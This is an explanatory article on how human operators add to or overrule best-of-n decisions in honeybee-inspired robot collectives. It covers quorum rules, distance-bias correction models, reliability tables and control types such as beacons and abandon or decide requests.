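# How human operators add to and overrule the decisions of robot collectives

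## How a robot collective decides, and where an operator can enter

A robotic collective is a large group of robots that sense and communicate only over short distances and act together without a central controller. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, set the minimum at 50 robots. Many researchers call such a group a "swarm". Engineers hope to use collectives for search and rescue, disaster response and environmental monitoring, and they base many of the robots' rules on the behavior of ants and honeybees. In a collective that imitates an insect colony, the robots work outwards from a shared base, the hub, where they exchange findings and decide what the whole group will do next.

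A robot collective often has to choose the best of several places or routes, which researchers call a best-of-n decision, where n is the number of options. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, a 2017 survey, counts a collective of N robots as having decided once at least (1 − δ)N of them favour the same option. The designer picks δ and keeps it well below one half. If δ is zero, every robot must agree. Each option has a quality, which the robots measure, and a cost, which is the average time a robot needs to take one measurement. The robots never measure the cost, but it affects the result because they can reach and re-check a nearby option more often than a distant one. This pull towards options that are easy to find and evaluate is called environmental bias.

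A human operator supervising the collective can add to its decision or overrule it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated robots and volunteer operators, so it provides little information so far about robots in the field.

### One decision, from search to move

*Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot collective that needs a new base. The operator has learned that a threat will soon reach the area around the hub, and the robots have no sensor to detect it. The paper's sketch of the problem includes a very good site inside the threatened area (here called the exposed site), an ideal site outside it (the sheltered site), and a poor site, also outside (the poor site).

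Crandall and colleagues simulated robots looking for a new base, following a mathematical model of honeybees choosing a nest. When the operator does nothing, each robot starts at the hub as an explorer, wanders outwards with small random changes of direction until it finds a site, and then flies back to report.

At the hub the robot advertises its site by "dancing", which means moving among the other robots and signalling what it has found. It dances for a time proportional to the site's quality, then flies out to assess the site again. The number of these round trips is also proportional to quality, so a site twice as good should get about four times as much advertising from each robot that finds it. Real bees produce a similar effect in a different way. According to American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006), a scout shortens her dance by about 15 circuits after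 each visit. A scout that starts at 90 circuits therefore performs 315 in all, while one that starts at 30 performs 45, so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in the total.

Robots recruit others to a site by advertising it with a dance. A robot that has finished dancing rests, then wanders the hub as an observer. When it meets a dancer, it flies out to assess the advertised site and may return to advertise it too. Support for a site, meaning the share of robots that currently favour it, can therefore grow quickly once the site has a lead.

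Support for the other sites also has to shrink. In the bees, scouts gradually abandon every site, and they abandon poor ones sooner. They also interfere with each other directly. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018) describes the "stop signal", which a scout may deliver to another scout dancing for a rival site. A bee that receives several of these signals becomes uncommitted again. In *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015) turned the bees' behaviour into instructions for artificial agents, with four processes: discovery, abandonment, recruitment and cross-inhibition (their name for the stop signal). Cross-inhibition matters most when two options are about equally good. The exposed and the sheltered site might well look equally good to the robots, and without some way to make supporters give up their site, the collective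 could stay split between them.

The robots then need a rule for when to stop deliberating. A quorum is the level of agreement at which they commit to an option, and it can fall well short of unanimity. Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, showed this for bees on a nearly treeless island off Maine. They watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes, counted the scouts at each box and filmed the dances. The swarms began to prepare for flight when 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one box, whether or not the dancers agreed. In a later test, reported in the American Scientist article, the researchers put five good boxes side by side so that the scouts spread out among them. Take-off came an average of 442 minutes after discovery, compared with 196 minutes with a single box. This test also used only four swarms, but the researchers had deliberately changed the crowding at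 each box, and take-off was delayed, as the quorum explanation predicts.

Robot designers implement the quorum in different ways. In the simulation by Crandall and colleagues, a robot counts the other robots assessing the same site. In the design that Cody and colleagues tested, a robot stores the last 15 messages it heard at the hub and detects a quorum when all 15 came from robots that are in the same state and support the same site. Reina and colleagues define the quorum as a fraction of the whole population. In the bee researchers' model, at least, a low threshold gives quick decisions that are often wrong, and raising it makes decisions slower but better.

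The robots that detect the quorum fly back and begin "piping", a signal that tells the others to get ready. Piping robots still advertise the site but no longer go out to reassess it. Once a set time has passed and a piping robot senses that all its neighbours are piping too, it commits and flies to the site, which becomes its new hub. Cody and colleagues use a similar chain of states, after which the robots become uncommitted again and begin the next decision from the new location. Many best-of-n studies stop earlier, when a majority has formed, but following the decision through to the move shows how late it is by then for anyone to object.

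Each of these stages can work as designed and the collective can still place the new hub inside the threatened area, because the exposed site scores well on everything the robots measure.

### Three reasons to have an operator

Crandall and colleagues' first reason for having an operator is to keep the collective in line with the mission. Robots react to their surroundings, but they have no model of the strategy behind their task, and that strategy can change while they work. In the example, somebody has to start the search for a new base because the robots have no reason of their own to leave.

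An operator can also supply information that the collective can't get from its own sensors and communications, such as news of a coming threat or the location of traps. Crandall and colleagues ran a simulated collective of 100 robots in ten environments, and it lost some robots to traps in every environment, including almost 40% in the worst one. A person who knew where the traps were could have warned the robots away.

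The remaining reason is that a collective may be badly tuned to its environment, or may have lost too many robots to judge its surroundings well. In two of the ten environments, most of the robots settled on an adequate site near the hub instead of the best one, which lay farther out among traps and obstacles. Here the operator makes up for a weakness in the design, and a better design would need less help. Crandall and colleagues expected that tuning or a larger collective would improve the results. Cody and colleagues later compared an existing decision model with one that compensates for distance. With the second model, their volunteers stepped in less than half as often to stop a choice that was already gaining support. Better algorithms are unlikely to reduce the need for the operator in the first two roles, because a robot cannot weigh a threat that it can't detect and hasn't been told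 about.

Other researchers give nearly the same list. Kolling adds debugging in an undated set of slides, *Human-Swarm Interaction*. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, adds that a person can take responsibility for decisions when the task is high-risk. This reason differs from the others because it would hold even if the operator never improved a decision.

### Supplementation, override and shared control

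Supplementation is operator input that the collective weighs along with what its robots have found. In the threatened-base example, the operator starts the search and places a virtual beacon outside the threatened area. The beacon attracts explorers to the safe side of the map, which makes them more likely to discover the sheltered site. They report it at the hub as they would any other site, and it still has to gain support on its quality, in competition with the other sites they have found.

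If the beacon pulls too hard, the robots search only around it, and Crandall and colleagues point out that they may then settle on the poor site nearby. With too weak a pull, they may still choose the exposed site. Even a well-judged beacon changes only where the robots look, so their estimate of the exposed site stays as high as before.

An override stops the collective's emerging choice or replaces it. If support for the exposed site is climbing towards a quorum, the operator can forbid that site, so that its supporters become uncommitted and the robots choose among the remaining sites. The operator can instead order the collective to commit to the sheltered site. Either order deals with the threat more reliably than a beacon does, but depends much more on the operator being right. If the report of the threat was false, the collective has needlessly lost a very good base. If the operator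 names the poor site by mistake, the collective moves there even though the robots' own assessments favoured a better one.

The same command may or may not count as an override, depending partly on how far the collective has got in its decision. Telling the robots to abandon a site that few of them favour changes little. Cody and colleagues took an intervention as a sign that the operator had overridden the collective, and they recorded one only when the operator told the robots to abandon a site that already had at least 10% support.

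In shared control, both the operator's input and the collective's own process shape the decision. The term comes from the remote driving of single robots, where the operator points the robot down a corridor and the robot steers around the obstacles. Crandall and colleagues propose a fairly strict version for collectives, in which the robots should treat human input as additional information and act on it by their usual rules. This amounts to supplementation. A looser reading also allows some overrides. If the operator forbids the exposed site, the robots still decide between the other two, so control is still shared. If the operator picks the new base before the robots have compared any sites, the collective seems to contribute only transport.

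The rule by which robots change their opinions may also affect how well a collective absorbs outside input. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares cross-inhibition with a simpler rule, direct switching, in which a robot copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Both rules were tested with information that did not reflect what the other robots favoured: stubborn robots that never changed their opinion, messages altered by an attacker, and opinions that robots took directly from the ground beneath them. Direct switching worked well without these disturbances but often ended in deadlock with them, while cross-inhibition gave faster and more cohesive decisions over a wide range of conditions. In 24 runs, 50 physical robots showed the same trends as the models and simulations. No operator took part, but an operator's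 message also comes from outside the robots' own exchange. If the result carries over, cross-inhibition should help a collective withstand a mistaken hint. It might equally make a correct hint less effective, and the experiments do not settle whether it does.

### What a fully central controller would give up

Letting an operator who knows about the threat decide everything would make the collective less tolerant of failures. A collective tolerates failures because no single robot matters much. If one robot in a hundred breaks down or badly misjudges a site, the others go on exploring and advertising without it. But when every decision has to pass through one controller, a fault in the controller or in the link to it affects all the robots at once.

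Crandall and colleagues call the human operator a potential single point of failure, especially when that person has wrong or incomplete information or cannot follow every part of the mission. The communication link can also fail. Barca notes that delays make it hard to know what a remote swarm is currently doing, and that in military use an adversary will often jam the radio. In the threatened-base case, a centrally controlled collective that lost contact halfway through would sit in the path of the threat and wait for instructions. A collective with its own decision process would at least finish choosing a base, and a beacon placed before the link failed might still have steered the search. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* points out more generally that full human control reduces a swarm to an ordinary multi-robot system.

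This argument is about robustness rather than accuracy. In one condition of the experiment by Cody and colleagues, the simulated robots neither recruited nor inhibited one another, so the 28 volunteers had to make every choice themselves. They chose at least as accurately as they did with collectives that could decide for themselves, though they took longer and sent about twice as many commands. They also did this condition last, after practising on the others, and no trial tested the situations in which central control ought to do badly, such as a lost communication link or a misinformed operator.

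### How this differs from steering a flock

Most earlier research on people and swarms was about flocking, in which robots move together like birds or fish, rather than best-of-n decisions. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* treats flocking as a continuous problem because the robots must agree on one direction out of infinitely many, whereas a best-of-n decision has a countable list of options and comes to an end.

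The operator's work therefore differs between steering a group and helping it choose a base. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), a person controls a helper robot, and a simulated flock moves away from it as sheep move away from a dog. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), people guided robots by swiping on a tablet and marked areas for them to avoid. An operator who steers can usually see the group turn and correct a bad instruction with the next one. An operator who helps choose a base has to shift the robots' opinions, which are harder to see than a heading, before the robots reach a quorum.

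Far fewer studies have looked at that situation. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reported only one earlier evaluation of how operators influence a colony-style collective making a best-of-n decision.

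## Measuring how often the collective is right on its own

Before designing an operator's controls, it helps to know how often the collective chooses the best option on its own. A designer should measure this rate, the collective's reliability, separately for each kind of decision, because a single average can hide the decisions where the collective needs help.

When Cody and colleagues ran simulated collectives with no operator, one of their two decision models chose the best target in 52.1% of decisions. It succeeded in 70.5% of easy decisions, where the best target was the one nearest the hub, but in only 6.8% of difficult decisions, where poorer targets were closer to the hub than the best one. An operator who knew only the overall rate would probably watch every decision with the same care.

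The average also changes with the mix of decisions, even if the robots and their rules stay the same. Those two rates would average 64% with nine easy decisions for every difficult one, and 13% with nine difficult decisions for every easy one.

Environmental bias accounts for much of the difference between easy and difficult decisions. Cody and colleagues call the bias positive when it helps the collective choose the best option and negative when it hinders that choice. A test in which every site is equally far from the hub removes the effect of distance. *A Geometry-Sensitive Quorum Sensing Algorithm for the Best-of-N Site Selection Problem* (2022) points out that many models of site selection, for insects as well as robots, had been tested only on such layouts. A high success rate in these tests is of little use to an operator whose best site may be farther from the hub than three worse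 ones.

### Two models of the same decision

Cody and colleagues released their comparison as a preprint in 2020 and published the journal version, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection*, in March 2021. Their original model, M1, adds a quorum stage to the design of Reina and colleagues. The bias-reducing model, M2, is M1 with two corrections for distance.

Let vᵢ be the value of site i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let sᵢ be its support. The models then use these probabilities:

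| Event | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment: an uncommitted robot joins site i | vᵢsᵢ | mᵢvᵢsᵢ |
| Inhibition: supporters of rival sites make a supporter of site i give it up | sum of vⱼsⱼ over all other sites j | sum of mⱼvⱼsⱼ over all other sites j |
| Abandonment: a supporter of site i gives it up unprompted | α/vᵢ | α/vᵢ |

The constant α is the lowest abandonment rate, the rate for a site of value 1.0. Supporters of a site of value 0.7 abandon it about 1.4 times as often. Recruitment and inhibition both grow with a site's value and its support, so a good site gains robots faster and competing sites lose more of theirs. The factor mᵢ is one of M2's corrections.

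M1's column doesn't include distance, but distance affects the result through the time robots spend travelling. A robot that leaves to reassess its site is away, on average, for as long as the round trip takes, and it can't recruit or inhibit other robots during that time. Each stay in the hub lasts about a ninth as long as an average round trip. Supporters of a distant site therefore spend less of their time in the hub than supporters of a near one, however good their site is.

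M2's first correction, interaction delay, makes a robot that has just discovered or reassessed a site wait in the hub before it starts recruiting. The wait is longer for nearer sites, because robots return from them sooner. Supporters of other sites can inhibit the robot while it waits. After a reassessment, the average wait is (τmax − τᵢ)/vᵢ, where τᵢ is the round-trip time to the site, τmax is the round-trip time to a site at the edge of the search area, and vᵢ is the site's value. The trip and the wait therefore add up to τmax on average for any site of value 1.0, regardless of its distance. Sites of lower value have longer waits, which also puts them at a disadvantage.

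The other correction changes how often robots interact once they are ready. The frequency factor is mᵢ = dᵢ/dmin, the site's distance from the hub divided by the minimum site distance. Supporters of a site at twice the minimum distance try to recruit and inhibit twice as often. They also send more of the messages robots use to detect a quorum.

These corrections need information that M1's formulas for recruitment and inhibition don't use. Each robot has to know how far away its site is, and the designer has to set the minimum and maximum distances in advance. M2 would presumably do worse if those limits were badly wrong, though Cody and colleagues did not test this.

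### A good site far away and a poor one nearby

A simplified calculation shows how much travel matters. Suppose two sites have equal support, one with a value of 1.0 at 350 m from the hub and the other with a value of 0.7 at 150 m. Suppose also that the time supporters spend in the hub falls in proportion to the distance they travel.

Supporters of the far site are then in the hub 0.43 times as much (150/350) as supporters of the near site. Under M1 the far site has an effective weight of 1.0 × 0.43 = 0.43, compared with 0.7 for the near site. The near site, though worse, recruits and inhibits about 1.6 times as strongly, and it keeps gaining as its support grows.

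M2 multiplies the far site's weight by 350/150, or 2.33, and leaves the near site's weight unchanged. This raises the far site's weight from 0.43 to 1.0, above the near site's 0.7, so the better site wins.

The simplification ignores the time that robots spend in the hub between trips. Counting that time, with an average trip to a site 250 m away, raises the far site's weight under M1 from 0.43 to about 0.47, still well short of 0.7. On the simplified figures, a perfect site has a lower weight than the 0.7 site once it is more than about 214 m from the hub.

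The calculation also leaves out M2's delay, which alone removes most of the near site's advantage in travel time. Together, the delay and the frequency factor could in principle overcorrect and bias the collective towards distant sites, but the test results below show no sign of this.

Honeybee-style rules can avoid this handicap. Reina and colleagues simulated 500 agents choosing between a site of value 1.0 at 2.5 m and one of value 0.7 at 1.5 m. The simplified calculation gives the farther site a weight of 0.6, so it should have lost, but the agents converged on it. Agents became available for interaction with the same fixed probability whichever site they supported, so travel time hardly mattered. Nearer sites still had an advantage, mainly because agents discovered them sooner, but it decided the outcome only when the two sites were equally good. In M1, by contrast, the probability of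 becoming available depends on the actual round trip. Because a timing detail can reverse the result, a designer who takes a decision model from a paper should measure the reliability of the version the robots will run.

### What the collectives chose without an operator

Cody and colleagues simulated four collectives at a time, each with 200 drones and its own hub. Every hub started with four targets at distances of 150, 250 or 350 m, with values between 0.7 and 1.0. Each drone judged these values with an error of 10%. The researchers ran 28 trials ten times with each model. They counted a decision as correct only if the collective identified the best target in its range and moved there.

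| | M1 (original) | M2 (bias-reducing) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct, easy decisions | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Correct, difficult decisions | 6.8% | 64.0% |
| Mean time, all decisions | 2.46 min | 4.79 min |
| Mean time, easy decisions | 2.18 min | 4.17 min |
| Mean time, difficult decisions | 3.20 min | 5.77 min |

A random pick among four targets would be right a quarter of the time, so M1 did much worse than guessing in difficult decisions. It tended to settle quickly on a poor target near the hub, even after a robot had discovered the best one. This fits the calculation above, in which the better site loses even though the robots have found it and measured its value correctly.

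Both the preprint and the article describe M2 as 57% more accurate in difficult decisions. The difference is 57 percentage points (64.0% versus 6.8%), so M2 was right more than nine times as often.

M2 took almost twice as long as M1 overall. In easy decisions, it took two minutes longer and was right about six percentage points more often, a gain the researchers do not list among their significant differences. M1 may well be the better choice for a mission with mostly easy decisions and a deadline. M2 also did better in easy decisions than in difficult ones. If its corrections had overshot, it should have done better in the difficult ones, so some pull towards near targets probably remained.

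Even the split between easy and difficult is rather coarse. M1's median success rate in easy decisions was 87.5%, well above the mean of 70.5%, so a minority of easy decisions went badly. In difficult decisions the median was zero, so for at least half of them M1 did not choose the best target in any repeat. A designer who finds such a wide spread within one category should look for what the bad cases have in common and measure them separately.

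How long a decision takes is also a clue to whether it will be right, but its meaning depends on how difficult the decision is. In easy decisions, both models were right less often when they took longer, with correlations of −0.37 for M1 and −0.44 for M2. In difficult decisions, M1 was right more often when it took longer, with a correlation of 0.44. An operator who doesn't know whether a decision is easy or difficult therefore can't tell whether slowness makes it more or less likely to be right.

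### More sites, hidden sites and lost robots

Reliability also depends on factors other than distance. In 2019, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested a simulated honeybee-style collective in several layouts before letting anyone control it (*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*). They began with 50 robots and equally distant sites, and ran 100 simulations for each number of sites.

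| Number of sites | Best site chosen | Average time steps to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65% | 12,534 |
| 12 | 60% | 19,797 |
| 24 | 48% | 26,170 |
| 48 | 39% | 33,201 |

The drop in correct choices somewhat overstates the harm. The researchers spread the site qualities evenly between 0.01 and 0.9, so the gaps in quality shrank as sites were added. The second-best site was about 0.18 worse than the best with six sites, but only about 0.02 worse with 48. Many of the wrong choices among 48 sites may therefore have made almost no difference to the mission, though the longer decisions are a problem whichever site the collective chooses.

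Ashcraft and colleagues then moved the best of 20 sites much farther out, and a collective of 100 robots chose it 52% less often and took 49% longer on average. (They report only the size of the drop, not the two rates.) In another environment, they placed poorer sites between the hub and the better ones. A robot in this simulation flies home as soon as it comes across a site, so robots that might otherwise have reached the better sites turned back at the poorer ones. The rate of choosing the best site fell from 95% to 55%.

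M2's corrections might not help much with blocked sites, because they depend on a site's distance, and a blocked site may be quite close to the hub but hard to discover. If no robot reports the site, M2 has no supporters' messages to strengthen. *The effect of uneven and obstructed site layouts in best-of-N* (Leaf and Adams, 2024) examines this kind of layout.

Crandall and colleagues used ten environments that differed in several conditions at once. Averaged over 30 trials, the share of robots that committed to the best site ranged from 99.5% in one environment to 3.3% in another. The mean across all ten was about 62%, which doesn't reflect how widely the results varied.

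These figures are shares of robots, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates above. They also combine two kinds of failure, losing robots to traps and committing to the wrong site. In the environment with the heaviest losses to traps, 60.3% of the robots survived, and all of them committed to the best site. In another environment, 58.0% committed to the best site and 20.5% to a different one. That 20.5% could come from the whole collective going to the wrong site in some trials or from the collective splitting in most of them.

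Ashcraft and colleagues found that larger collectives chose the best site more often but took longer. Zakir and colleagues found in 2025 that larger collectives using cross-inhibition were also more accurate, because chance fluctuations were less likely to tip them towards the worse option. In their simulations, however, the time to reach a decision hardly changed with size. A collective that has lost a third of its robots to traps may therefore be less reliable than it was when its designer tested it at full strength.

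### Building a reliability table

A designer can put all this into a table with one row for each kind of decision and columns for the results. The rows should cover the conditions that are known to affect reliability and are likely to occur in the mission: where the best site lies relative to the others, how many sites there are, how much they differ in value, whether anything blocks the way, and how many robots remain.

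Reina and colleagues define three measures that can serve as the columns. Effectivity is the share of runs in which the collective reaches a quorum within the time limit. Among those runs, the success rate is the share in which it chose the best option, and convergence time is the average time taken. Effectivity and success rate are both necessary, because a collective that decides in only half its runs, and is right in 90% of those, gives the operator a correct answer within the time limit in only 45% of all runs.

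The two failures also tend to come from different designs. In Zakir and colleagues' tests with biased information, cross-inhibition sometimes produced a clear majority for the wrong option, while direct switching tended towards deadlock. The measured accuracy of direct switching could also be misleading, because a nearly even split sometimes drifted briefly past the 75% threshold and counted as a decision. A designer can avoid this by checking that the majority lasts, or by requiring the robots to commit and move, as Cody and colleagues did.

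It also helps to decide in advance the smallest difference in quality that matters. Reina and colleagues call this the resolution and measure it as the difference in value between two options divided by the value of the better one. They set it at 0.15 in a test where every agent could reach every other. When the difference was larger than that, collectives of every size except the smallest (ten agents) were right at least 90% of the time. When the difference is below the chosen resolution, either answer can count as correct. A simpler alternative is an extra column for the average value lost through wrong choices, which would distinguish a collective that picks an option worth 0.9 over one worth 1.0 from a collective that picks one worth only 0.7.

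Each row needs enough runs to narrow the uncertainty in its success rate. If a collective succeeds in 65 of 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 74%. With 30 runs and the same success rate, the range widens to roughly 47% to 79%. By this standard, the difference that Ashcraft and colleagues measured between 6 and 12 sites could be due to chance, but the drop from 65% to 39% is too large to be.

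The hardest part may be choosing rows that an operator can recognise during a mission. Whether a decision is "easy" or "difficult" depends on where the best site is, which the collective is still trying to find out. The designer can label simulated decisions this way because the designer knows the best site. In the field, the operator sees only the sites reported so far, their estimated values and the support for each. It would therefore help to add rows for situations the operator can see, such as "support is growing fastest for the nearest site, and a farther site looks better". The designer can then count how often the collective was right in simulated runs that looked like this. These rows would also be a better basis for deciding when the system should ask the operator for a decision.

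### What simulated reliability leaves out

These rates come from simulations of idealised robots. Reina and colleagues modelled agents as points that could pass through one another. Cody and colleagues assumed that drones flew at a constant 60 km/h for at least an hour and exchanged messages over a distance of 30 m. They acknowledged that many commercial drones can fly for only about 25 minutes, and that fast movement makes communication between drones harder. The targets in their simulations did not move or change value during a decision.

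Zakir and colleagues gave their physical robots a fairly easy test, choosing between two floor colours in an arena. Even then, the results differed slightly from the predictions when the robots were close to full agreement, probably because some got stuck at the arena's edges. The comparison of different group sizes also left out physical interference, which can hinder decisions when many robots share a small space.

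Crowding and battery life could matter more for M2 than for M1, because under M2 robots wait in the hub and decisions take longer. At the average decision times in the simulation, a drone that can fly for 25 minutes could take part in about ten M1 decisions before recharging, but only about five M2 decisions.

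## Choosing the controls for adding information and for overruling

Different failures in the reliability table call for different controls. If the robots often miss the best site because poorer ones block the way, the operator needs a way to change where they search. If they find it but a nearer site gains support faster, the operator needs a way to add or remove support. If the collective deadlocks between two equally good sites, the operator needs a way to pick one.

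### Four categories of control

Crandall and colleagues divided the controls for hub-based collectives into four categories, according to how the operator's input reaches the robots.

In parametric control, the operator changes the settings of the robots' own rules, such as how long they explore, dance or rest. If the robots keep advertising poor sites and the operator can't see where the good ones are, the operator can shorten the dances. Support for the poor sites then grows more slowly, so the robots keep searching. A single change reaches the whole collective and needs little supervision afterwards. But the result is hard to predict, because shorter dances also slow recruitment to a good site once a robot finds one. Crandall and colleagues warn that parametric control may not suit novices. Their preliminary interface includes a more visual version, in which the operator drags on a circular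 display around the hub to send more or fewer explorers in a given direction for a limited time.

Control by association means steering a few robots, real or virtual, that influence the rest through ordinary contact. An operator can't steer hundreds of robots one by one but may manage a handful, and the operator's influence grows with the number steered. Crandall and colleagues left this type of control out of their interface because the hub receives too little information about where individual robots are.

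In environmental control, the operator places virtual objects that the robots can sense. The 2017 interface has one that attracts explorers ("bug bait") and one that repels them ("bug bomb"). Pointing at a place on a map is easy to understand, but it helps only if the operator knows more about that place than the robots do. It can also take a lot of attention, because the objects expire and the operator has to wait before placing another. The designers accepted this drawback so that a distracted or absent operator could not leave the robots stuck in one place.

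Strategic control works at the level of the mission. The operator may choose a prepared behaviour from a "playbook", such as finding a new nest, or change how much each feature of a site counts towards its quality. Crandall and colleagues call the second option quality attribution and were still developing it in 2017. In the threatened-base example, the operator could make distance from the old hub count in a site's favour. This would lower the robots' rating of the exposed site, which a beacon cannot do. With strategic controls, the operator needs to know the least about how the robots interact, but these controls are riskier because robots with no model of the strategy can't correct a bad order.

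Controls in the same category can differ in strength. A strategic order, for example, can be as mild as starting a search or as forceful as naming the new base.

### Investigate, abandon and decide

Cody and colleagues let their volunteers issue three requests, each of which changed the state of some of the 200 robots in a collective. Because the operator communicated only with the hub, the design did not need radio contact across the whole search area.

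| Request | Effect | When the system refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 10 uncommitted robots (5%) begin to favour the target | The target is outside the collective's range |
| Abandon | Supporters in the hub become uncommitted, and the collective ignores the target | Fewer than 2 robots favour the target |
| Decide | 2 robots (1%) commit to the target and spread the commitment | Less than 30% of the robots favour the target |

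Suppose a good target has 20 supporters, or 10% of the collective, and the operator wants the robots to choose it. The system accepts a decide request only once the target has 60 supporters. If no robot joins or leaves for any other reason, the operator needs four investigate requests, which raise support to 30, 40, 50 and then 60. The operator can then send a decide request to complete the choice.

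The number of requests needed will vary in practice. Going from 20 to 30 supporters raises the probability of recruitment by half, so a good target may reach 60 supporters after two or three requests. It may need more than four if supporters of other targets keep inhibiting the new recruits. Late in a decision, fewer than ten uncommitted robots may remain, and the request then stays in progress.

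The investigate request is a form of supplementation because the ten robots become ordinary supporters of the target. They go out to assess it and may abandon it, and supporters of rival targets can inhibit them. But these checks were fairly weak in this experiment because the poorest targets were not much worse than the best. An operator who kept sending investigate requests could probably build a lot of support for a mediocre target.

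An abandon request can add to the collective's decision or overrule it, depending on how much support the target already has. The robots cannot outweigh even an early request. A request stays active until the operator cancels it or the collective reaches a decision.

The request has to stay active because most supporters are away from the hub at any moment. Under M1, only about six of 60 robots supporting a target at an average distance would be in the hub when the operator sends the request. The others become uncommitted as they return. A round trip to a target 250 m away takes 30 seconds, so an operator who sends the request just before the robots reach a quorum may be too late.

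The operator also can't use the abandon request to rule out a target in advance. In the threatened-base example, the operator would have to wait until at least two robots favoured the exposed site. A repellent placed near that site could act earlier, but only while it lasted.

A decide request changes only two robots, compared with ten for an investigate request, but its effect is much stronger. Committed robots stay in the hub, where they continually meet others, and any deliberating robot they interact with also commits, regardless of the target's value. If every committed robot converted one other robot in each round of meetings, two would become more than 200 in seven rounds. The real process would be slower because most of the robots are out flying.

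The 30% rule is meant to ensure that the collective has explored before the operator decides for it. If the robots discovered, assessed and recruited for a target on their own, they will have some evidence for it by the time it meets the threshold. But the rule as described counts every supporter, including those the operator added. In the worked example, 40 of the 60 supporters come from investigate requests, and the operator can then use that support to justify the override. To make the threshold measure the robots' own evidence, a designer could count only the supporters that joined without a request, or only those that have since assessed the target themselves.

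None of the three requests helps with a site that no robot has discovered. Targets appeared on the operator's map only after a robot had found them and returned to the hub. If the reliability table shows that the collective's main problem is undiscovered sites, the operator needs a control that affects the search.

### Two kinds of beacon

Ashcraft and colleagues built two such controls into their honeybee-style simulation in 2019. In both, the operator places a beacon on the map to affect robots within a certain radius.

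The weaker type, Attractor 0, acts only on robots that are already exploring. An explorer that enters the beacon's radius has an 80% chance of being drawn towards the centre. The stronger type, Attractor 1, does the same but also sends some of the observers at the hub out to explore in the beacon's direction. These robots ignore any site outside the radius of a beacon.

Attractor 1 is stronger mainly because it keeps some influence until the collective decides. At the start, many robots are exploring and either beacon can affect them. Later, most robots are assessing sites or recruiting for them, so few are left for Attractor 0 to attract, but Attractor 1 can still draw on robots waiting at the hub.

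Attractor 1 also changes which sites get reported. Ordinary explorers turn back at the first site they find, but a robot sent out by Attractor 1 flies past any site outside the beacon's radius. This should make Attractor 1 useful when good sites are blocked, but it also means that robots will miss a better site on the way to a misplaced beacon. In simulations with a stubborn operator, Attractor 1 could push the collective to any site on the map, while Attractor 0 left the robots more freedom to choose the best one.

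A designer can adjust a beacon's strength by changing its radius, its duration, and the chance that a robot ignores it. In the user study, which used Attractor 1, a beacon lasted about 7.1 seconds and robots ignored it 20% of the time. Keeping one beacon active continuously would therefore take more than eight placements a minute, which is a burden for an operator with other things to watch. A longer-lasting beacon would need replacing less often, but a misplaced one would also affect the robots for longer.

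### From a hint to an order

The controls can be put in a rough order of strength, starting with those that leave most of the decision to the robots.

| Control | What the operator changes | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon or repellent for explorers | Where some robots search | A mistake costs little, because the robots still compare the sites they find |
| Beacon that also redirects robots at the hub | Where robots search and which sites they report | It works late in a decision and can reach blocked sites |
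| Investigate | Support for one reported target | It helps a good target that is losing to a nearer one |
| Quality attribution | How robots value every site | It corrects a wrong valuation without naming a site |
| Abandon | Which targets remain available | It rules out one bad choice and leaves the others open |
| Decide | When and where the collective commits | It can end a deadlock or save time once a target has support |
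| Order to move to a named site | The whole choice | It works even if the robots have no evidence |

Other parametric controls have no fixed place in this order. Slightly longer rests may change nothing, while greatly shortening the dancing time could stop the collective from deciding at all. Six investigate requests in a row may also affect the outcome more than one early abandon request.

A designer could begin with the weakest control that fixes the failure in the reliability table, and add a stronger one for cases where the operator has information the robots can't check. For the threatened base, that might mean a beacon on the safe side of the map and an abandon request for the exposed site. The experiment by Cody and colleagues can't show how much each request contributes, because the volunteers had several available at once.

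### Selecting robots or placing beacons

The best-known comparison between giving orders to robots and placing cues on the map favoured orders. In 2013, Kolling, Sycara, Nunnally and Lewis asked 32 people to control simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. In one condition, operators used selection control, drawing a rectangle around some robots and telling them what to do. In the other, they placed beacons, which gave the same instructions to any robot within range. Both conditions offered seven behaviours, including stopping, spreading out, moving to a point and moving away from one.

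The task was foraging rather than a best-of-n decision. Objects containing information appeared at random places, and the robots had to find them, stay close enough to collect the information, and remain linked to a base station by a chain of radio contacts. The score was the amount of information that reached the base. Participants trained for 25 minutes and then completed seven five-minute missions.

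| Average per mission, 100 robots | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected per instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Operators with beacons gave fewer instructions but changed the behaviour of far more robots, and many of these changes seem to have done harm. The more robots each beacon affected, the lower the score tended to be (correlation −0.45). There was no such correlation with selection. A beacon in this experiment stayed until the operator removed it, so it also affected robots that came into range later and might have been doing something useful.

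Scores fell more with beacons than with selection as swarms grew. Between 50 and 200 robots, the fitted score fell by about 220 points with beacons and 120 with selection, even though the researchers gave the robots in larger swarms weaker sensors and radios to keep each swarm's overall capability about the same. Kolling and colleagues suspected that beacons take longer to learn, because a mistake persists, and that trained operators might do better with them. Their small test with two experienced operators gives little support to this idea. The operators collected a larger share of the available information with selection in six of the seven missions.

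The comparison also needs a third condition, in which the operator does nothing, because in some environments the swarm did better without human control. In the open environment, robots moving at random collected 64% of the information, compared with 49% under selection and 38% under beacons. Random movement also did better than both methods in an environment with two rooms. In the three environments with more complicated obstacles, selection did slightly better than random movement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

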